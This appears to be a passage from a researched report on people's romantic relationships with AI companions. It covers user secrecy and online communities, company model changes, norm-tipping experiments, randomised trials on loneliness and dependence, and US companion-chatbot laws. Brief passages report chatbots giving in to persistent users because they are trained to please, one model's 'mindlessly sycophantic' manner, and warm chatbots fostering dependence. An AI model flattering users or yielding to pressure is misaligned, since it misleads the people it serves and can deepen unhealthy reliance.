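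Some users disapproved of themselves. A man in Zhang and Xie's study wondered why he was chatting with ChatGPT when he clearly had friends. Zhang and Xie use the term "normative uncertainty" for users' wider lack of settled rules about whether such a relationship is legitimate, how long it should last and what loyalty requires.

The interviewer also affects what users admit. Two of the main researchers in Pang and colleagues' study had tried AI intimacy themselves and told participants so. Several participants were relieved that they didn't have to defend themselves, and gave details they would have kept from a sceptical interviewer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their familiarity with this culture could make them too favourable to it. If users hold back from sceptical interviewers, some probably hold back from pollsters too.

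A couple might hide premarital sex for years, but a pregnancy could expose the woman within months. An AI partner is easier to keep secret indefinitely. It leaves traces too, such as messages on a phone or a subscription on a bank statement, but they don't become more obvious with time, and the user can remove many of them. The woman who married ChatGPT created more evidence herself by ordering custom rings engraved with words from ChatGPT, and she was afraid to wear them when her husband was at home.

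This secrecy protects users from the kind of punishment that unmarried mothers suffered. It also means that people who disapprove rarely have to deal with a case in their own family. Parents who condemned premarital sex had to decide what to do when their own daughter became pregnant. Many treated her harshly, as the British adoption cases show, so exposure did not reliably change minds. But a father who thinks AI romance is pathetic may never learn that his daughter has an AI boyfriend, so he has no reason to reconsider. Private use could therefore spread for years without changing the opinions of non-users, as seems to have happened with pornography.

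### Finding other users

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened in December 2024. It had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it and more than 75,000 by the time Lee and colleagues published their paper, though some of these may only be curious. About 28% of the posts in the earlier study sought reassurance from other members, and 11% argued for wider acceptance of AI relationships. Some members had found the forum through posts elsewhere on Reddit that attacked it. One was shocked and relieved "to see people like me", so the mockery had advertised the community to someone it was aimed at.

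A user who assumed that nobody else had an AI partner learns on the forum that thousands of people do and see nothing wrong with it. One member wrote that people with such bonds would fill a city if they all gathered in one place. Family and colleagues still disapprove, but the user now has other people to compare themselves with.

Members also learn how to answer critics. Some say that an AI companion is a different kind of relationship, not a substitute for a human one. Others argue that bullying isolated people only isolates them further. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska similarly told Tait that insulting someone for having an AI companion could do more psychological damage than the companion itself. The moderators ban discussion of whether AI systems are conscious because they say it derails the forum. The ban probably also makes members' position easier to defend, because they can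 say that the relationship helps them without claiming that the chatbot loves them back.

Chinese users can also defend their relationships by linking them to otome games, romantic video games aimed at women that many of them already know. Some of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed described their AI partner as an extension of that hobby. This makes the relationship sound familiar, but also less serious than some of them feel it is.

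A community can make a hidden practice visible, but the attention exposes its members to harassment. As public interest grew, the people Lee and colleagues interviewed came to prefer private or invitation-only groups, where strangers were less likely to harass them. Those who suspected their companion was more than a machine had another reason to leave public groups, because people on Reddit told them they were mentally ill. A private group still gives its members company and advice, but outsiders can't see how many people belong to it or how ordinary most of them are.

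Support from other users can also make outsiders' opinions matter less. One of Pang and colleagues' participants had been alone with her AI for years before she began posting songs they had made together. Praise for the songs encouraged her to join in on Rednote, where she made friends, and she said that such support left users "not caring a lot what the others think". This is a good way to live with disapproval, but someone who no longer cares what her relatives think has less reason to try to persuade them.

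### Telling family and partners

A parent on Reddit told two children about an AI boyfriend based on the rapper Drake. The older child stared, and the younger asked to join in their "late-night studio sessions". Another user's closest friends and family were distraught and "looked at me like I had lost my mind". Damage to relationships with family or friends came up in 2.1% of posts. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees avoided the risk by telling their adult children that they used the chatbot for business.

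Users will often choose to disclose an AI partner to the people most likely to react well. This makes disclosure look safer than it would be for someone with less sympathetic relatives, and those who hear tend to be people who needed little persuading.

A husband or wife is harder to avoid. Five of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said they had a human partner, and four of the five had told that partner about the AI. On Reddit, 4.1% of posts came from people whose human partner knew and 0.7% from people who were hiding it. These figures probably overstate openness, because people who hide an AI partner from a spouse have good reason not to volunteer for an interview or post about it. In the Institute for Family Studies survey of young couples, by contrast, regular users often kept their companions secret.

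One husband asked his wife to stop using her AI companion. She replied that she did love the companion, but in a different way, and that it took nothing away from him. Another interviewee said that his wife didn't mind, because she liked how happy it made him. These accounts all come from the users, and none of the studies included interviews with the husbands, wives or girlfriends, who might have described the same conversations differently.

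Ma and colleagues report the most detailed arrangement. An American truck driver spent Valentine's Day stargazing with his AI girlfriend, using a telescope connected to his phone so that it could "see" the sky. His human girlfriend was jealous, and after a lot of discussion they agreed that he would no longer buy the AI gifts or take it on dates, but that everything else was fine, including talking to it. She objected to things he might have done with another woman, which resembles the survey results on cheating, where people seemed to judge an AI rival much as they would a human one.

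### Rules that users make for themselves

Many users borrow the customs of marriage. One Reddit user wears rings for two AI partners and got "some validation" from holding "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding". Weddings used to make couples respectable because other people recognised them, but nobody has to recognise a wedding with a chatbot, and some people jeer at it. When a stranger asked another user if they were insane for wanting to marry a robot, the user had a picture made to celebrate the insult.

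Some users worry about the AI's consent, although they know it is software. One member of the Reddit forum was in love with an AI but didn't want to "force it" into a relationship. Six of the 30 people in Pang and colleagues' study deleted the written instructions that set their companion's personality, so it could be more independent. One of them said even giving the companion a prompt "felt like bullying him". When Ma and colleagues were recruiting volunteers, some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined.

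It is unclear how much this consent means. Another Reddit user proposed to an AI, which refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The user kept courting it until it agreed. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, so a persistent user can probably get a yes from most of them. Not everyone thinks that consent matters, either. One woman in Pang and colleagues' study called her companion a tool, often scolded him over trivial matters and enjoyed his constant apologies.

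Users disagree most about exclusivity. Ten of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed were not exclusive, and nine had several AI partners. Eight of Pang and colleagues' participants thought a person could have both a human and an AI partner. Others disagreed. One woman thought having both would be disrespectful to the AI, and said she would end things with it honestly if she met someone. A woman in Zhang and Xie's study was hurt when her AI partner chatted happily with another character during a role-played date. She had assumed it would be loyal but had not clearly said so in its instructions.

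If AI companions are a new kind of relationship, their users should develop rules that don't simply copy those for human couples. The evidence so far is mixed, since users have borrowed rings, weddings and jealousy from human relationships, but giving up control over a partner's personality has no obvious human equivalent. Users have not agreed on a code they could explain to outsiders. Defenders of premarital sex had an easier task because an unmarried couple could follow the familiar rule of fidelity.

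### When a company changes the companion

In February 2023 the company behind Replika suddenly removed the app's erotic role-play. Pang and colleagues recount that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide hotline numbers. After protests, the company restored the feature for existing users. Users of another companion app, Soulmate, could not get their companions back after it shut down.

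A similar protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many people's companions, with GPT-5 with little warning. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again, but some users found the restored version stricter. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed dealt with such changes and how to cope with them. One user "couldn't stop crying" after an AI husband of ten months rejected them for the first time. Another applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. A few people preferred GPT-5, including one who was glad their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

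Lee and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the Reddit forum day by day. It had been growing slightly more positive until GPT-5 came out, then grew slightly more negative. The daily changes were tiny, and people with complaints may have been more likely to post, so this is weak evidence about users in general. Many interviewees responded by copying their saved conversations and instructions to another company's chatbot. Some found their companion much the same there, while others had to accept small changes.

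The people who sell individual characters can also end a relationship. One woman in Ma and colleagues' study learned that the creator of her partner's character had sold it, and she wrote a farewell story so she could say goodbye properly. Users sometimes end the relationship themselves. Of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants, seven had broken up with their companion at some point, and five of those had gone back. One said being without her companion felt "like taking drugs", apparently meaning withdrawal.

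Lee and colleagues asked 43 survey respondents who influenced their relationships with their AI companions. The AI company ranked below the user and the companion, but above the online community and the user's own social circle. Software updates seemed to matter more to these users than their friends' opinions did. People who cared more about their friends' disapproval may already have given up their companions and so been missing from the survey.

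OpenAI could change the personality of thousands of people's partners on the same day. No maker of the Pill had this kind of power. If a company stopped selling one brand, a woman could switch to another, and her boyfriend would not change. Changes to AI companions also bring hidden users into the open. The Reddit member who was relieved to find similar people discovered the forum during the switch to GPT-5, and users who protested together at Replika and OpenAI sometimes got a companion back. But the same protests give critics an argument that nobody could use against the Pill. A friend who had come to accept someone's AI partner might object again after seeing that person mourn it following an update.

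## Controlled experiments: how norms tip and what companions do to users

When a woman tells her friends about her AI boyfriend and they accept it, an interviewer can't know whether they would have accepted it a year earlier, or whether she would be less lonely without him. Researchers can answer questions like these by randomly assigning people to different experiences, because any later difference between the groups is then probably due to those experiences. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to change the norm about AI companions, but researchers have changed other norms this way, including some that existed only in a laboratory.

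### How a minority changes a convention

A tipping point is the share of people acting in a new way at which most of the rest switch too. Earlier estimates, from theory or observation, ranged from 10% to 40% of a group. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured the tipping point in a game.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who kept using an alternative name whatever the others did.

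In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other members were. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A rough calculation based on the researchers' model shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each player remembers the last twelve partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group use the new name, the chance that at least seven of twelve random partners used it is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times as high. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely.

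Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% tipping point is not universal. Their players had no feelings about the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match a partner. The researchers calculated that a bias towards the old name would raise the tipping point only slightly, but people who find AI romance degrading have more than a slight bias against it.

### One person can stop the change

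People differ in how many others must act before they will. Suppose ten colleagues each secretly have an AI companion. The first would admit it without waiting for anyone, the second once one other person had, the third once two had, and so on. The first admission prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all ten have admitted it.

Now suppose the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others.

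| How many others each person waits for | How many people tell |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

The first person still tells, but nobody else is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two offices would look almost identical in a survey, even though everybody is open in one and nine people in the other are hiding the same thing from each other.

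In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied what sets these thresholds. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, players were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but players' preferences gradually switched until everyone would have earned more from green. Players who chose differently from their partner paid a penalty, which grew with the share of the group choosing the other colour, so the first people to choose green paid the most.

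The tipping threshold in this game is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*, where *b* is the extra money a player earns from the preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty. If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, the threshold is 43% of the group. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold falls to 30%. Once the share of players who have switched passes the threshold, the remaining players earn more by switching too, even if they think their own choice won't influence anyone.

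Players who expect to influence others will switch sooner. Under the same model, a player in the 43% version would switch first only if she thought this would make the change happen more than six rounds earlier. In the 30% version, one and a half rounds would be enough.

| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
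| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of what players prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others choose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

(The economists' own summary for general readers, VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, gives ten successes out of twelve for the poll and public information together, one more than the working paper.)

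Faster news about other players' choices hardly helped. It made players less likely to try green, apparently because they learned sooner that most others were still choosing blue. A poll worked much better because it showed what players wanted, whereas their choices showed only that they were conforming. If the same is true of AI companions, constant posts mocking users could discourage them from speaking up, even in a group where many people don't object to companions.

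When players could set the penalty, they kept it too high for change to happen. According to VoxEU, those who still preferred blue first chose high penalties, and players who wanted green then raised theirs too, to avoid the losses of a messy transition. *Modelling social norms* uses the term "false enforcement" for punishing people who break a rule that the punisher privately dislikes. A man with an AI girlfriend might do this by joining in when his friends laugh at someone else's.

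Most players who led the change lost money by doing so, even when it succeeded. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform than other players. This may be another reason the first people to talk publicly about an AI partner are unlikely to be typical users.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

The students in the colour game knew how the group's preferences were changing, but outside a laboratory people often have to guess, so pluralistic ignorance like that of the landlords in 1972 can arise.

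*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, who attended in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though they were paid for accurate guesses and knew roughly half of the other men.

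The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Then they offered each man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32% of the men who had heard the figure, compared with 23% of those who had not.

The effect lasted beyond the session. Three to five months later, 6% of men in the uninformed group reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and 1% that their wives had been to an interview. In the informed group, the figures were 16% and 6%. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

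In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised that share by 15 percentage points.

The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Other men saw the same list without the item on women working. The difference between the two groups' averages put support for that item at 80%, close to the figure from the direct question, without showing how any individual had answered.

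Men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives had the most mistaken beliefs about what other men thought of it. People rarely discuss AI companions either, since many users tell nobody, so they could easily be wrong about what others think. But the Saudi researchers could tell men that most other men already approved, whereas in American surveys most people say they are uncomfortable with AI romance or opposed to it. If 30% of students accepted it and their classmates guessed 10%, learning the true figure might comfort a user, but it would also confirm that most students did not accept it.

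Misperceptions can also vary between closely related questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but questions about how a mother's job affects her family produced markedly different patterns. Researchers would therefore have to measure beliefs about AI friendship, AI romance and AI romance within a marriage separately.

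### Do tipping points apply when people can act alone?

In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, a player who was alone in using the new name lost money in almost every round, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot loses nothing if nobody else does. The number of chatbot users can therefore grow one person at a time, without reaching any tipping point, and a sudden jump might just mean that a better product has come out.

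The threshold example fits telling people about a companion much better than using one, because the reaction to telling depends on how many others have already told. Reaching the threshold also depends on which group is counted. Only 4% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots for companionship, but two open users in a circle of eight friends make 25%.

The confederates in the naming game also acted openly. If a quarter of adults had an AI companion but only one user in five told anyone, only 5% of adults would be known users. Premarital sex shows how much secrecy can matter. Well over a quarter of the single women in Kinsey's 1920s generation had broken the marriage norm, but mostly discreetly, and the norm survived for decades.

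Even full openness might not change the minds of people who sincerely disapprove. The players switched because they were rewarded for agreeing with others, not because they had come to think green was morally better. A father who thinks his son is wasting his life on a chatbot gains little by agreeing with neighbours who think otherwise. He may stop saying so once his view becomes unpopular. That would weaken enforcement of the norm and make his son's life easier, but the father would still disapprove.

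Encouraging people to adopt a new behaviour can also backfire. In the model of green habits in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can set off tipping, do little or produce a backlash, depending on how burdensome the new behaviour is for each person and how much people care about others. A campaign to normalise AI companions could likewise work among students who already use chatbots but provoke a backlash in a congregation that had barely thought about them.

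*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that handshaking suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 arrived. Everyone had heard the same news and knew that everyone else had too, so nobody had to wait for a few people to risk going first. No comparable event has yet suddenly made it common knowledge whether having an AI companion is normal.

### How people judge someone with an AI partner

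An experiment on stigma would be simple to run. Researchers could write a short description of a man with a job, some friends and a hobby, and randomly vary whether he has a girlfriend, an AI girlfriend or no partner. Readers would then rate his warmth, competence, honesty and other traits. If they rated the man with an AI girlfriend the same as the man with no partner, the stigma would mostly be about being single, but if they rated him lower than the man with no partner, it would be about the AI.

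No one appears to have published this comparison. The closest evidence is about people who use AI to write to others. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who gave various tasks to AI. They rated those who used it for personal messages as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

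Some of these judgements might carry over to people with AI partners. Observers may see choosing a partner with no needs as a lazy way to avoid the work of a relationship. The lower trustworthiness rating seems less likely to carry over, because a wife who receives an AI-written love letter may feel cheated, while a single man takes nothing from anyone by having an AI girlfriend.

Users expect a different criticism. Comments that people use AI "because no one loves them" made one young woman in Chen and Hiniker's study doubt herself. Such comments are closer to pity than to a charge of laziness. An experiment could show whether she was right about what others think. If she was wrong, the Saudi method of correcting beliefs might work after all.

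### Trials of companion use

Four randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 tested how regular conversations with a chatbot affect people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI). Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared Replika with word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Li (2025) compared a chatbot with a fellow student (*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, later published in a journal).

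| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main result for loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free topics |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | No detectable effect |
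| Li | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence diary | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |

**Loneliness.** Li's participants were in their first term at university, when many students have few friends nearby. The chatbot group texted "Sam", which the researchers had designed to listen, sympathise and avoid judging. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people felt less negative straight after texting Sam, but by the end of the study they were as lonely as those who had written a sentence a day in a diary.

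Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human students' messages, but participants offered far less empathy to Sam than to another student. The researchers suspect that looking after someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely. A fellow student can also invite you to a party. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to Sam. But the human pairs had met briefly before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the result surprised Li, who had expected the AI to be about as helpful as a random student.

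The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the most precise estimate. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. After a month, people with warm and cold chatbots had the same emotional health, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out all but a tiny difference. People who had discussed personal matters were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed British politics. The difference was about the same as that between the 48th and 50th people in a line of 100 ranked by emotional health.

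**Time with other people.** In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants felt a little less lonely after the four weeks but also socialised a little less. They all used a chatbot, so both changes could be due to holidays or the season. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and people may well talk to a chatbot for longer when their friends are away.

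Longer studies without random assignment have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but this can't fully make up for the missing answers. 404 Media reports that another study, by Li's laboratory, followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months and also linked higher chatbot use to higher loneliness.

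A chatbot might have better effects if it is meant to prepare people for human company. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which men who had long been single practised dating in a guided simulation. They reported less loneliness and distress afterwards. Unlike Sam, which was offered as a friend, this AI was meant to complement human relationships.

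**Dependence.** Kirk and colleagues found that people grew more attached to the warm chatbots while enjoying them less. In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet users of warm chatbots reported being an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants said goodbye to their chatbot when they could have just left.

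The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because their attachment rose while their enjoyment fell. Scores could rise or fall in only four combinations, so a person whose answers drifted at random could easily land in this one. The comparison between groups is more informative. Warm chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with cold ones. Warm chatbots combined with personal conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with cold chatbots combined with political conversations.

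None of this shows addiction in the clinical sense, in which people keep using something despite serious harm to their health or livelihood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when Guingrich and Graziano checked on their participants four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether.

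The trials provide little evidence about people who fall in love with a chatbot. Researchers assigned the conversations, most lasted only a few minutes a day, and nearly three-quarters of participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had never used a companion app. The technology has also improved since. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the best models at the time, and a more capable companion could be more helpful or harder to give up.

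### What proof of harm or benefit would change

In the colour game, the tipping threshold was lower when players gained more by switching. By the same formula, a behaviour that harmed the people who adopted it would have a threshold above 50%. Acceptance of companions should therefore be easier if they are proven to relieve loneliness and harder if they are proven to deepen it.

The effect of trial results on attitudes would depend on why people object to companions. A mother who fears that her daughter will become isolated might relax if a long trial found no such effect, but the same result would not reassure a wife who regards her husband's chatbot as a rival. Evidence of a health benefit could give users a respectable reason to mention a companion, much as menstrual disorders gave some women an acceptable reason to take the Pill. If that evidence later proved wrong, attitudes could reverse,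 as they may have with opioids.

A trial that finds no average effect is unlikely to settle the argument. If companions made one user in ten much lonelier and another one in ten much less lonely, the effects could cancel out in the average. Both sides would still know people whose experience seemed to support their view, such as a widower who started going out again or a student who stopped going out.

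Attitudes may also change through use, before anyone has proved a benefit. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who had used a warm chatbot for four weeks placed it 14 points closer to friend than people who had used a cold one did. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 6 points, and somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no lasting effect on the wish for companionship or the belief in consciousness. People who want a companion may still disapprove of other people having one, and most participants still saw the chatbot more as a tool than a friend. But millions of people now talk to a fairly warm chatbot every week for ordinary reasons, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to the level of warmth that had the strongest effects.

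## Laws, company rules and religious teaching on AI companions

American state laws on AI companions regulate the companies that offer chatbots, and none forbids an adult to have one. Most of their restrictions protect children. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

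### The first laws: New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and was the first such law in the country, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers software that simulates a lasting human relationship, including intimate, romantic and platonic ones. The software must also remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it is arguable whether it covers ChatGPT.

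Companies in New York must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell every user that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. It too requires a plan for dealing with suicidal users. But a company has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled or the company knows that the user is a minor. A woman who knows that her Replika boyfriend is software might therefore never get a reminder in California, whereas in New York she would get one every three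 hours.

Such reminders protect people from deception, but the users whom researchers interviewed about their AI partners already knew they were talking to software. Reminders probably do more for a confused or very young user than for someone who has knowingly fallen in love with a chatbot.

A California company must also suggest a break every three hours to users it knows are minors, and take reasonable measures to prevent its AI companion from producing sexual images for them or telling them to have sex. These duties will soon be replaced.

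### The laws that start in 2027

The newer state laws share a basic structure, with a few duties toward all users and a longer list for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions, covering any public service that mainly simulates human conversation. The details vary by state (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). For example, Georgia and Washington extend the crisis rules to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

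California's second law goes much further. Adam's Law takes its name from Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. It passed the state senate by 39 votes to 0 and the assembly by 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies that let children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

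- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to hide how much they use it

By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

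Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Padilla's office says the new law's limits on what chatbots may say to children build on AB 1064, so Newsom accepted part of the bill he had vetoed. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June 2026.

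Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in California's protections for minors. The state's existing duties toward known minors end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second state law in October 2026, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines a companion so broadly that it covers almost any chatbot that can hold a conversation. For minors it bans twelve kinds of feature, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not use personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier. These rules would prevent a 16-year-old from having an AI girlfriend and change how an ordinary homework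 assistant talks.

| Law | Takes effect | Who can sue | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm, or their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for an intentional violation; actual losses in private suits |
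| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Under Adam's Law, a careless mistake that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. But a family suing over emotional harm would have to show serious distress.

### What these rules mean for an adult

The laws deal with several different matters, and some of them affect adults more than others.

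| What the rule governs | Example | Effect on an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' access | Age checks in California and New York | Must show their age to get the full product |
| Disclosure | New York's reminder every three hours | An interruption |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis plans in all the state laws | Software checks private conversations for warning signs |
| Sexual content | Bans on explicit material for minors | None under these laws, once the company knows their age |
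| Dependence | Limits on flattery, memory and romance for minors | None, once the company knows their age |
| Legal status | Laws and bills against legal personhood for AI | Can't legally marry an AI, but may hold a ceremony |

Adults will probably notice age checks most. In New York, a company must establish that a user is an adult before offering them a chatbot that implies a personal relationship. In California, a company can either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Under the second option, an adult could be limited to two hours a day with a chatbot that never flirts. A company that specialises in AI romance will presumably check ages and exclude minors, which also spares it most of the other duties.

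On a phone, the age check may take no effort. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California will require operating systems to ask for the user's age when an account is set up and pass an age bracket to each app. In a web browser, ticking a box won't be enough, and the company may have to estimate the user's age from their face or check an identity document. These checks could put off people who keep their AI partner secret. New York's law tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to offer at least one method that either doesn't involve government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information after the check.

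An age check is less intrusive than what many unmarried women faced when they asked for the Pill. A doctor in 1965 might want to know whether a woman was engaged, but a chatbot company needs to know only that a user is over 18, whether married or single.

The crisis rules intrude more on private life, because software has to examine what users write, including messages to an AI romantic partner, to notice that someone is suicidal. Most people would probably accept this to prevent a death, but it means New York requires some monitoring of adults' most intimate conversations with AI. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made, without any information that identifies users.

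Laws on the legal status of AI hardly affect what people do at home. Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare any marriage between a person and an AI system void. No state recognises such marriages, so this provision would mainly express disapproval. A wedding ceremony like the one a woman held with ChatGPT would still be legal in Ohio.

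### Congress and the companies

Federal legislators have concentrated on children too. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The SAFE KIDS Act of June 2026 responds to concerns about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill introduced in July would prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

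The House and Senate disagree about how strict online safety laws for children should be. The House passed a package of such measures on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, including some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

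Congress could also weaken the state laws. Many states regulated AI despite President Trump's warnings against it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the bill covered the chatbot laws, adults in New York might lose their reminders and children might lose most of their protections.

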